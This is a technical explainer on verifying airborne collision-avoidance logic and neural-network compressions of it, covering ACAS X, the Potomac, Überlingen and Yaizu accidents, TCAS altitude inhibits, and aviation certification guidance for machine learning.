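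Boniol and colleagues ask whether the "ground truth" should be the exact logic in the tables or higher-level specifications of how aircraft ought to behave. If engineers always treat the tables as correct, no property can reveal a fault in them, but if they always defer to the properties, they might damage a good table to satisfy a badly written property.

They also added an eleventh property, which requires a clear-of-conflict advisory when an intruder directly behind the ownship flies in the same direction and no faster. All five tables satisfy it, but the test is easy because such an intruder cannot catch up. The tail chase that Bak and Tran found falls outside this property because its intruder is almost ten times as fast as the ownship. A researcher could use the same diagrams to look up the newer tables' advisories along that encounter and check whether they still include the harmful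 right turn.

### Deriving a requirement from flight dynamics

Jeannin and colleagues looked for faults in the airliner tables by working out where each advisory is safe from the motion of the aircraft, without using the scores. Their requirement does not depend on the costs or probabilities used to compute the table, so it can expose mistakes in those choices.

Consider an advisory to climb at a vertical speed of at least *u*. The pilot must accelerate upwards at *a* or more until the aircraft reaches that speed. If the aircraft starts with vertical speed *v*, below *u*, the lowest path that still obeys the advisory has the height

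$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + vt & \text{if } t < (u-v)/a \\[4pt] ut - \dfrac{(u-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

In a head-on encounter, let *r* be the initial horizontal distance, *r*ᵥ the closing speed and *h* the height of a level intruder relative to the ownship's starting height. The climb advisory is safe if, at every time *t* ≥ 0,

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \text{ ft} \quad\text{or}\quad h < h_n(t) - 100 \text{ ft}$$

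At every moment, either the two aircraft must be far enough apart horizontally or the intruder must be far enough below. Any other path that obeys the advisory is at least as high as *h*ₙ, so it is safe too. The condition for descending is the mirror image. Jeannin and colleagues extended this reasoning to aircraft approaching from any direction and checked the proofs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. If every advisory meets its condition when the system issues it, no near mid-air collision can occur as long as the aircraft move as assumed. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later treated the problem as a game.

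Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height and the system advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second. At the required acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s², the ownship reaches that speed in 3.1 seconds and climbs 39 ft in that time. It is 100 ft above the intruder after 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft are still more than 5.6 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

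The answer depends heavily on what the pilot may do before responding:

| Ownship's behaviour after the advisory | Time needed before horizontal separation is lost |
|---|---|
| Climbs at once | 5.6 seconds |
| Flies level for 5 seconds, then climbs | 10.6 seconds |
| May accelerate downwards at half of gravity for 5 seconds, then climbs | About 45 seconds |

In the last case, the aircraft could lose about 200 ft and be descending at more than 4,800 ft per minute before the pilot starts to comply. Few pilots would do this by chance, but a proof that allows any acceleration up to half that of gravity has to cover it. So a requirement derived from physics also depends on a judgement about which behaviour the system must withstand.

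### When the requirement was too strict

The ACAS X designers objected to the first version of this requirement. Under it, an advisory had to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, although the system can change its advice a few seconds later. Early in an encounter, ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory such as "do not climb" and gives a stronger one only if the threat persists. Many of these mild advisories failed the requirement, and the designers considered those failures false alarms.

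Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a *safeable* advisory as one that is already safe or can still be made safe by a later advisory. To check this, they calculate the lowest and highest positions the ownship could reach by the time the pilot follows the next advisory. They then consider the strongest climb from the lowest position and the strongest descent from the highest. If either keeps the aircraft apart, the original advisory is safeable.

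They compared both requirements with the advisories in development version "run 13" at every one of its 648 billion grid states. This took about eight days on 480 processor cores. A state counted as a conflict only if the table's advisory failed the requirement and another advisory would have met it. The researchers repeated the check under 16 combinations of delay and acceleration. In the four combinations below, each pair of times gives when the pilot starts to follow the first and second advisories:

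| Response times | Ownship's free acceleration | Conflicts with "safe" | Conflicts with "safeable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 seconds | Almost none | 15.4 billion | 266 million |
| 0 and 1 seconds | Up to half of gravity | 15.5 billion | 399 million |
| 5 and 7 seconds | Almost none | 14.8 billion | 32 million |
| 5 and 7 seconds | Up to half of gravity | 15.3 billion | 899 million |

Revising the requirement to allow for later advisories removed at least 94% of the conflicts in each of these cases. The table did not change, so most of the original 15 billion conflicts came from the requirement. Changing the table to satisfy the original requirement would have made the system issue strong advisories much earlier and disrupt pilots more.

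The remaining conflicts make up between 0.005% and 0.14% of the grid, depending on the assumed response. A lower percentage does not always mean a safer table, because the conflict count excludes another 11 to 14 billion states that had no safeable advisory. When a longer delay makes every advisory fail in a state, that state drops out of the count.

A conflict also doesn't prove that the table has a dangerous fault. Meeting the conditions guarantees safety, but some advisories that fail them are safe too. For example, the safeable condition requires a single follow-up advisory, fixed in advance, that works for every path the ownship might take, while the real system can choose its follow-up after seeing which path the pilot takes. Each conflict gives engineers a state to investigate that the table's scores would not have revealed.

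Passing this check would not prove the whole system safe. The check covers only grid points with exactly known positions, while the running system interpolates between grid points using uncertain measurements. It also assumes that the intruder keeps a constant velocity. The results concern the vertical logic for airliners, so they do not show whether the horizontal ACAS Xu tables contain similar faults.

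### Applying the same regions to networks

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the safeable requirement to test nine VerticalCAS networks. Reluplex can handle only straight boundaries, so they replaced each region's curved edges with line segments, chosen so that the search covered every unsafe state. They divided the result into 42,032 small regions and searched each for an unsafe advisory where a safeable one existed.

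After 11 hours, the solver had found 3,957 counterexamples, in 9.4% of the regions. (The paper gives 9.14%, which does not match its counts.) A region fails if the advice is unsafe at even one point in it, so 9.4% is not the share of states with unsafe advice. In about two-thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict".

In one serious case, the network advised "clear of conflict" across a large area where a collision was imminent but still avoidable. The researchers suggest using such cases to refine both the policy and the network. They had already overridden part of the table. When a collision had become unavoidable, the table tended to advise "clear of conflict", which was optimal under its cost function but not advice they wanted an aircraft to follow. So when less than six seconds remained before the aircraft lost horizontal separation, their system used the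 advisory for six seconds.

Many other counterexamples came from a requirement that no practical network could meet. Suppose that, in some state, climbing is safeable only if the intruder is less than 40 ft above the ownship, and descending only if it is more than 40 ft above. The network would have to switch from advising a climb to advising a descent at exactly 40 ft. If it switches at 41 ft, its advice is unsafe between 40 and 41 ft, and the solver reports a counterexample. A lookup table with heights stored every 50 ft would also fail, because rounding to the nearest stored height would make it switch at 25 or 75 ft.

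The researchers propose checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable. This gives the network some freedom to switch advisories, but it excludes the states where choosing the right one matters most. They did not run the safeable check on the VerticalCAS table itself, so their results don't show which faults the networks inherited from the table and which were introduced by compression. Checking the table's advisories in the same 42,032 regions would show which faults the table shares with the networks.

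## What happens when a system works as specified and aircraft still collide?

The accidents in this section involved TCAS II, whose logic is a set of hand-written rules rather than a neural network or a score table. A neural network that reproduced these rules exactly would have behaved the same way. In each case the equipment did what its specification required, so checking it against the specification would have revealed no fault. The gaps were in the specification, which excluded one situation and relied on assumptions about the other aircraft and the pilot.

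### The Potomac collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a CRJ700 regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 278 ft above the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, attributes the accident mainly to the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and to an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It lists the limits of the alerting equipment as a contributing factor.

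The route allowed helicopters to fly at up to 200 ft. At that height over the river's eastern shore, a helicopter would pass about 75 ft below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. That is within the 100 ft vertical limit for a near mid-air collision, so one could occur even if both crews flew exactly as planned.

The jet's TCAS II version 7.0 announced "Traffic, traffic" nineteen seconds before the collision. This was a traffic advisory, and airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre on one alone. The announcement gives no direction, so a pilot has to find the other aircraft on a cockpit display before searching for it outside. The FAA estimates that recognising an approaching aircraft, deciding what to do and completing the manoeuvre takes about 12.5 seconds. That left the crew six or seven seconds to find a dark helicopter against the city lights while they were lining up with the runway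 and slowing down. They noticed it about one second before impact.

Investigators later asked two airline crews to fly the same approach in a simulator, with a traffic advisory at about the same point. One crew found the workload moderate. The other crew's captain started looking for the traffic, found that the jet was now too high, and abandoned the landing. Both pilots in that crew rated the workload 7 out of 10, which the scale describes as not tolerable. The captain added that the real aircraft would have been harder to fly in that night's gusts.

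### Why TCAS advised no manoeuvre

At higher altitudes, a traffic advisory becomes a resolution advisory if the threat grows. TCAS II suppresses all resolution advisories below set heights above the ground, called altitude inhibits, which are 900 ft for a descending aircraft and 1,100 ft for a climbing one. Flight 5342 was already below 900 ft, so its crew received no instruction to climb or level off. Wagner (2026) told the NTSB's board in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that "TCAS worked as designed".

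The inhibits exist to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers set them, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Pilots must obey a resolution advisory at once, even if it contradicts the controller, so a false one could disrupt a landing when the crew has little time and height to spare. Other limits stop TCAS from advising a descent when the aircraft is already low.

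Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, so designers could filter out many of the false alerts that such aircraft trigger. According to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the inhibit altitudes to take advantage of this.

Besides the nuisance alerts caused by ground traffic, TCAS often issues resolution advisories when pilots are deliberately passing close to each other by sight. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on the two routes past the airport came within 500 ft of each other 348 times. Nearly all of these encounters ended without a collision, and a lower inhibit altitude could have produced a resolution advisory in many of them.

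The inhibit can also mislead a crew that has forgotten it. When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories, only one answered correctly. A pilot who expects a serious threat to trigger an advisory may take the absence of one to mean that the threat is not growing.

### What other equipment would have done

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with several collision-avoidance systems. The NTSB simulated cockpit traffic displays that use ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position (ADS-B Out), but ground stations could have relayed its radar position to a receiver (ADS-B In) in the jet.

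The systems would have given different kinds of warning to different crews:

| Equipment | Crew warned | Time before the collision | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II (actual) | Jet | 19 seconds | "Traffic, traffic" |
| ACAS Xa with current inhibits (simulated) | Jet | About 27 seconds | Traffic advisory only |
| ADS-B In display with spoken alerts (simulated) | Jet | 59 seconds, then 35 seconds | Direction, distance and relative height of the helicopter |
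| Tablet application on the helicopter (simulated) | Helicopter | 48 seconds | Direction, distance and relative height of the jet |
| Prototype ACAS Xr (simulated) | Helicopter | Not published | Manoeuvre advisory in some runs |

ACAS Xa would have given its traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than TCAS, but it has the same inhibit altitudes, so it would not have advised a manoeuvre. In FAA studies cited by the NTSB, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and produced 65% fewer alerts overall, but those average gains would have been little help to this crew. The NTSB describes the algorithms of ACAS X as based on machine learning, although the system's tables come from dynamic programming. The inhibit would have blocked the manoeuvre advisory whether the software used a table or a perfect neural-network copy of it.

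Lincoln Laboratory therefore also tried lower inhibits. It ran each configuration at least 100 times with different surveillance errors. The simulated pilots did nothing in response to traffic advisories, but followed a first resolution advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. These are the reductions in the risk of a near mid-air collision, compared with TCAS II as it is now:

| Configuration | Reduction in risk |
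|---|---|
| TCAS II, with resolution advisories down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, with resolution advisories down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| Prototype ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS II unchanged on the jet | More than 50% |

The Xr prototype stops issuing alerts below 200 ft, so it could not help in some runs. The laboratory expects a much larger benefit if that limit falls to 100 ft.

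These percentages apply to one real encounter, which ended in a collision. They do not show how often lowering the inhibit altitude would disrupt a safe landing, or whether it would cause collisions elsewhere. The assumed five-second response is also favourable, since a crew as busy as the one that abandoned its simulated landing might take longer. On the other hand, the simulated pilots never act on traffic advisories, so the percentages exclude any benefit from ACAS Xa's earlier advisory.

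The ADS-B display would have given the jet's crew the most time, but it does not advise manoeuvres, and the NTSB did not estimate how much it would have reduced the risk. No certified ADS-B In product was available for the CRJ700 at the time.

An early warning is useful only if it reaches the crew. The application on the helicopter's tablets could have announced the jet at "12 o'clock, 2 miles, 500 ft above", but the crew's helmets could not play sound from the tablets. Army pilots told investigators that they did not watch their tablets while flying low along these routes. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter's instructor had not positively identified the jet, although he twice reported having it in sight, so the warning might have mattered a great deal.

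### Could simulated encounters have exposed this gap?

The altitude inhibit was a documented design choice, so nobody needed a simulation to discover it. A simulation could have shown how much it reduced protection against collisions, but only if it included helicopters passing beneath landing aircraft, kept the altitude inhibits switched on, and separately counted the near mid-air collisions in which the system gave no manoeuvre advisory. If engineers leave out low-altitude encounters because the system is not meant to act there, the risk ratio looks better than it should.

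To choose a better limit, engineers would need to weigh the collisions a lower inhibit prevents against the landings it disrupts. The simulation would therefore also have to include aircraft waiting on the ground and pilots passing each other safely by sight. Data for such a model existed. Between October 2021 and December 2024, FAA monitoring near the airport recorded an average of 390 occasions a month when an aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically.

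### Recommendations and legislation by December 2026

The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the accident, which do not bind the bodies that receive them. Several concern collision avoidance:

- The FAA should require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and have it retrofitted to existing ones.
- The FAA should study whether ACAS Xa can safely issue advisories at lower altitudes and, if so, require the lower limits across the fleet.
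- RTCA should finish the ACAS Xr standard, and the FAA should then require the system on helicopters in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports.
- Every aircraft that must broadcast its position should also carry an ADS-B In display with alerts that the crew can hear.

Congress has concentrated on ADS-B In. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill would have required ADS-B In on civil and military flights in busy airspace. The Pentagon withdrew its support, and the bill failed in the House by one vote. The House later passed its own bill, the ALERT Act.

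On 17 November 2026, negotiators from both chambers announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that already have to carry ADS-B Out. The Senate's bill had set a deadline of 31 December 2031 (UA.News, *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment*, 2026). Congress still had to approve a final text, and the military provisions remained under negotiation (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). Those provisions were still unsettled in December, when the Army postponed plans to resume training flights near the airport (AVweb, *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*).

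KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* describes the compromise bill as an attempt to address all 50 recommendations. The terms reported so far deal with traffic displays and do not mention the altitude inhibits. The FAA has meanwhile reduced the hazard by removing the relevant section of the helicopter route and barring controllers near the airport from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

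### When the other aircraft does the opposite

When two aircraft with TCAS II are at risk of colliding, their systems coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works as long as neither crew does the opposite of what its system advises. Twice in 17 months, a controller's instruction led a crew to do the opposite.

On 31 January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two Japan Airlines flights near Yaizu and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They narrowly missed each other, but the 747's last-second dive injured about 100 people.

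On 1 July 2002, a controller responsible for traffic over Überlingen in southern Germany told a Tupolev Tu-154 to descend because a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was at the same altitude. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller while the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

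TCAS II version 7.0 could reverse an advisory during an encounter, but EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* explains that it could fail to do so when the aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other vertically, as can happen when both are descending. Version 7.1 monitors whether each aircraft is responding correctly. If one is not, the system reverses the advisory for the crew that is complying and changes the other crew's advisory to match what their aircraft is already doing. At Überlingen, version 7.1 would have advised the 757 to climb. EUROCONTROL had proposed such a change before the accident. It concluded from its analysis that the change would have prevented the collision if the 757's crew had followed the reversal and the Tupolev had kept descending.

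An example with invented numbers shows why the timing of a reversal matters. Two aircraft at the same height both descend at 1,500 ft per minute, so they gain no vertical separation. One crew then receives a reversal, responds after 2.5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a third of gravity towards a climb of 1,500 ft per minute. The aircraft pass about 500 ft apart if the reversal comes 15 seconds before closest approach, but only about 33 ft apart if it comes 5 seconds before.

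Simulated encounters could have exposed this fault, but only if they included crews that manoeuvred against their advisory, in the same direction as the other aircraft. In many simulations, a pilot who ignores an advisory just carries on as before. That would not have revealed the fault, because if the Tupolev had stayed level, the 757 would have descended safely away from it.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues found some collisions of this type when they stress-tested ACAS Xa, and considered the pilots' movements extremely improbable. That is reasonable if each pilot's errors are independent of the encounter. But a controller who notices the same conflict may issue an instruction just as TCAS issues its advisory, without knowing which direction TCAS will choose. A realistic model would have to generate the controller's instruction from the conflict and let some crews follow it. The closed-loop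 proofs for VerticalCAS do not cover this case because they assume an intruder that always flies level.

### An instruction that pilots misread

Version 7.1 also changed the wording of an advisory. In version 7.0, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent to a value shown on the cockpit display, which could be 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 ft per minute. The spoken words did not indicate whether to increase or reduce vertical speed, and according to EUROCONTROL's guide, pilots in many cases increased it. Version 7.1 replaced the advisory with "Level off, level off", which always calls for level flight.

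Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 ft per minute towards another that is flying level 1,000 ft above it, and they will be closest in 25 seconds. Ignoring the time it takes to respond, the result depends on how the pilot understands the advisory:

| Pilot's action | Vertical separation at closest approach |
|---|---|
| Keeps climbing at 2,000 ft per minute | 167 ft |
| Slows to 1,000 ft per minute, as advised | 583 ft |
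| Speeds up to 2,500 ft per minute by mistake | 42 ft |

In this example, the aircraft would have avoided a near mid-air collision without any advisory. The logic selected a good manoeuvre, but a pilot misread the advisory and made the encounter worse.

The jet in the 2025 Potomac collision still carried version 7.0 rather than the revision, but the NTSB found that the differences between the two versions did not affect its simulations of the accident.

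A simulation that assumes every pilot understands the advisory gives the same result whatever words the system uses. To expose the wording problem, it would have had to include pilots who sometimes respond in the wrong direction, with a separate error rate for each spoken advisory. Engineers cannot get these rates from an encounter model built from radar tracks. They would have to measure them in cockpit trials or compare flight recordings with the advisories that crews received.

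## What evidence do aviation certification rules ask for?

To get collision-avoidance equipment approved, a manufacturer must show a regulator that the requirements are right and that the equipment meets them. Aviation has separate standards for these two tasks, written for software whose instructions a person can read. A neural network makes it harder to show that the equipment meets its requirements, and most of the new guidance on machine learning addresses that difficulty. The guidance is less help in showing that a score table gives good advice.

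### How conventional software gets approved

Under ARP4754B, engineers begin by listing the ways each aircraft function could fail and rating the consequences. For collision avoidance, they would rate a missing advisory separately from a wrong one, because a wrong advisory can endanger an aircraft that was safe. The worst consequence sets a development assurance level, from A for failures that could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more evidence.

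The engineers then write requirements and validate them. They can use analysis, modelling, tests, experience with similar equipment and engineering judgement.

DO-178C, the software standard, takes the resulting requirements as given. The software team breaks them down until they are detailed enough to program from, and links each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Every piece of code must also trace back to a requirement. The team then measures how much of the code its tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

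TCAS II has an altitude inhibit that must suppress resolution advisories below 900 ft in a descent. In the code, this requirement becomes a comparison that engineers can find and test at 899 and 901 ft. Those tests confirm that the inhibit works, but they don't establish that 900 ft is the right height, which is a matter for validation under ARP4754B.

For ACAS Xu, most of the requirements are already set out in DO-386, the performance standard that RTCA developed jointly with EUROCAE. According to minutes from RTCA (2021), committee members had commented on the draft and agreed how to resolve the comments. Before publication, they still had to check the changes, confirm their approval and refer the document to the governing bodies of both organisations.

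According to Christensen and colleagues, the standard covers conditions including ground speeds up to 600 knots and head-on surveillance out to 14 nautical miles. The standard's horizontal advisories direct the aircraft to turn towards a target track angle, and the system can combine them with vertical ones. A network that returns one of five turn advisories therefore covers only part of the standardised output.

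In three of the four collisions that Bak and Tran published, the intruder flew faster than the speed limit of 600 knots (about 1,013 ft per second), so a manufacturer could argue that those three lie outside the required conditions. The wrap-around collision, with an intruder at 390 ft per second, would still count. Someone would also have to justify the limit, since a strong tailwind can push an airliner's ground speed above it.

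### Why engineers cannot trace weights to requirements

The 45 public ACAS Xu networks contain about 599,000 weights and constants. The code that uses them is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. A handful of inputs can exercise every line of that loop and both outcomes of its only decision. These tests would achieve full code coverage but show almost nothing about the networks' advice, which depends on the weights and constants.

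Each weight influences the scores in many states, so no single weight implements a requirement such as "turn right for an intruder from the left". Comparing the weights with an approved set would not help much, since networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes the stored file but not the network's outputs.

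A score table is hard to read too, but each entry belongs to one state, so a manufacturer can compare its copy with the published table entry by entry. The manufacturer doesn't have to explain the entries, because the standard makes them part of the requirements. With a network, engineers have to compare outputs instead. For example, formal verification of one collision-avoidance network showed that the ownship did not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance (Cofer, 2023).

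### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" in place of the missing links between requirements and code. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes it as EASA's equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. Developers have to provide evidence that they have met objectives covering the data, the training and the finished model.

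Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA draws machine-learning development as a W because the developer verifies the trained model both before and after converting it to run on the aircraft.

| Stage | What it would involve for an ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the component | State that the network must match the table, and over which ranges of distance, angle, speed and τ |
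| Data management | Show that the training data cover those ranges, for instance by using every table entry |
| Learning process management | Choose the network's size, its training target and its loss |
| Training | Fit the weights |
| Learning process verification | Compare the trained network with the table |
| Implementation | Convert the network into code for the aircraft's computer |
| Verification and integration of the converted model | Repeat the comparison on that computer |

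Repeating the comparison matters because conversion can change the scores. If the aircraft's computer stored scores as whole numbers, the toy encounter's scores of −9 and −9.4 would become equal.

The ranges in the first row form part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component has to work. Pagetti says the ranges for ACAS Xu initially came from the lookup tables. A domain taken from the tables cannot be used to find conditions that aircraft will meet but the tables omit.

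Christensen and colleagues also adopt a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system. They assume European Class C airspace, in which every intruder broadcasts its position by ADS-B, and a pilot who decides whether an advisory is safe before following it, whereas TCAS crews must respond at once. The helicopter in the Potomac collision was not broadcasting its position, so evidence gathered under these assumptions would not cover that encounter, even if the network met every objective.

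### Where the rules stood in late 2026

Applicants in Europe still had draft guidance rather than settled rules. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Issue 02 covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on Proposed Issue 03, which also explores advanced automation (Level 3). An unmanned aircraft whose autopilot follows ACAS Xu without waiting for a pilot might belong in Level 3.

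EASA is developing the binding rules separately. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rules on Issue 02 and link them to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* dates the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) presented NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 as its current work, both still proposals.

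The industry standard was also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, with publication planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Christensen and colleagues, who cite EASA's June 2026 draft, still call the standard "forthcoming". EUROCAE lists a companion report with supporting information for June 2027, so applicants may have to wait for help interpreting the standard even after it is published.

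In the United States, the FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024, which distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. A compressed ACAS Xu table would be the first kind, which is easier to assess because its behaviour stays fixed. The roadmap sets out principles rather than detailed objectives, and the FAA has preferred to develop its methods through individual applications. The FAA is also a member of EASA's rulemaking group, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

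### An assurance argument for a hybrid ACAS Xu

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) used the draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324 to build one for ACAS Xu. They warn that parts of the case may have to change because it reflects their reading of an unfinished standard.

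All five of them had worked with Damour on the safety net for ACAS Xu, which came with an earlier assurance case of about 120 elements. That version shows how the main claims fit together for a "hybrid" controller, meaning the networks plus the safety net:

| Claim | Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The table is an acceptable description of what the system should do | The published standard and the authorities' recognition of it | The table's own approval |
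| The requirements for the networks, the safety net and the switch between them are right | An argument that each part must reproduce the table's decisions | The table's own approval, plus the design of the hybrid |
| Engineers have found and corrected every situation in which a network gives the wrong advice | Results from the verification tools for each box of inputs, and the list of exceptions | The networks |
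| The safety net and the switch work | Conventional software evidence under DO-178C | The added code |
| The hybrid behaves properly in whole encounters | Simulations that compare it with the table | The hybrid, with the table as the reference |

The whole argument depends on treating the table's decisions as the requirement. If a regulator accepts this, engineers can use a computer to check whether the network gives the same advice as the table, instead of having to show separately that the advice is safe. Treating the table as the requirement is reasonable because a manufacturer who installed the original table would not have to justify its contents, so it would be odd to demand more evidence about the table from one who compressed it.

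The approval extends to the hybrid only where it reproduces the approved system. DO-386 describes a system that combines scores across uncertain positions and several intruders, while the safety net guarantees only the best advisory, and only for one known state. The verification results also cover only one pair of speeds, less than 1% of the boxes at τ = 0. Engineers would need results for the rest to claim that they have found every wrong answer.

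Damour and colleagues include a "defeater", an explicit reason why the argument might fail, which is that using standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity. They respond with the simulations in the last row, which they describe as validation. These simulations could reveal an error in the hybrid that the box-by-box check missed, but not a hazard in the lookup table, because the hybrid would share it.

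Pagetti, who co-wrote both arguments, gives a better requirement to test against. In her slides, she states the intended function as keeping the intruder out of the ownship's envelope, without mentioning the table. An engineer could simulate the hybrid and count how often the intruder enters the envelope. Damour and colleagues planned further simulation and reachability analysis of the complete subsystem, which could supply this evidence if it measured separation between the aircraft rather than agreement with the table.

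### Matching safety nets to EASA's objectives

Christensen and colleagues listed 11 objectives from EASA's Issue 02 that a safety net fulfils or partly addresses. Seven concern the trained model, and four concern the converted model. Their evidence for all 11 comes from comparing the network with the table at every grid point.

The comparison is strongest as evidence of generalisation, which is how well a model performs on inputs outside its training data. Objective LM-04 requires a measurable limit on the error, but statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks. Here engineers can check every input, so the safety net reduces the error to zero. Checking every input should remain practical for a larger system. At 20 microseconds per decision, the speed of the HorizontalCAS safety net, the estimated 1.2 billion states in one part of ACAS Xu would take about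 seven hours.

The same comparison also satisfies objectives LM-10 and IMP-11, which require verification against requirements, if the table is the requirement. Engineers would have to repeat the comparison for the converted model on the aircraft's hardware, because Christensen and colleagues measured their system on a workstation.

The case for stability and robustness is weaker. Stability concerns how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Comparing each grid point with the table shows only that the safety net is as stable as the rounded table, not how stable either is. Because the software rounds its inputs, a difference of a few feet can select another grid point and another advisory. For inputs outside the permitted ranges, Christensen and colleagues rely on range checks and leave the response to the rest of the system.

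Proposed Issue 03 would split LM-04 into a limit estimated in advance and a limit confirmed by testing. A safety net would satisfy the testing part, but Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the advance estimates are still too loose for large networks. EASA has not endorsed their mapping. None of the 11 objectives covers whether the table that the network copies is correct, so a network that perfectly copied a dangerous table could also meet them.

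### Intent, correctness and innocuity

A proposal that grew out of an FAA initiative would make the missing question explicit. Instead of following a fixed set of procedures, an applicant would argue that the product has three "overarching properties":

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete, given what people need the system to do.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
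- Innocuity: anything in the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Most published evidence for a compressed ACAS Xu concerns correctness. The box-by-box checks, the grid-point comparison and the safety net all show how closely the system follows the table.

Innocuity would cover what the network does where the table specifies nothing, such as between grid points if the software does not round. The 2016 network may have avoided some collisions by alerting earlier there, but its developers would still need to show that the earlier alerts do no harm elsewhere. Nobody can pick out and delete the weights responsible for an unwanted alert, the way programmers can remove conventional code that serves no requirement.

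The table's approval is supposed to establish the intent property. Much of the evidence for intent would come from methods that ARP4754B already allows.

### What evidence of intent would look like

Operational data can show whether the logic handles the encounters that aircraft actually have. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* is a useful model. It targets 95% confidence and bases the number of simulated encounters on that target. Many results exceeded 99%, although limited resources left some below 95%. The report also covers a separate set of encounters in which aircraft level off 1,000 ft apart, because these are the main cause of unwanted advisories in Europe. A similar study of ACAS Xu would start from problems that operators of unmanned aircraft report, but there is less experience to draw on.

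Experts can review the assumptions behind a table, plots of its advice and recordings of individual encounters, even though they cannot usefully read millions of scores. The ACAS X designers' objection to an overly strict safety requirement shows how useful such a review can be. Experts also need to repeat the review as technology changes. The TCAS inhibit altitudes, for example, stayed the same after better transponders had weakened the case for them.

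Simulation with revised assumptions tests whether the advice depends on a guess. For example, the VerticalCAS table of Julian and Kochenderfer is based on the assumption that, each second, the intruder has a 50% chance of keeping its vertical speed and a 25% chance each of accelerating up or down at an eighth of gravity. An intruder that starts in level flight therefore has a 12.5% chance of accelerating in the same direction twice and climbing or descending at about 480 ft per minute after two seconds. In the US radar data for the lowest altitude layer, an aircraft within 400 ft per minute of level flight had only about a 0.7% chance of leaving that range in two seconds.

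The assumption may be deliberately cautious, but it could also cause unnecessary alerts. A computer solves the VerticalCAS model in a few minutes, so engineers could recompute the table with probabilities closer to the radar data and list the states where the assumption changes the best advisory. For ACAS Xu, only the developers could do this, because the published standard does not explain how they optimised the tables.

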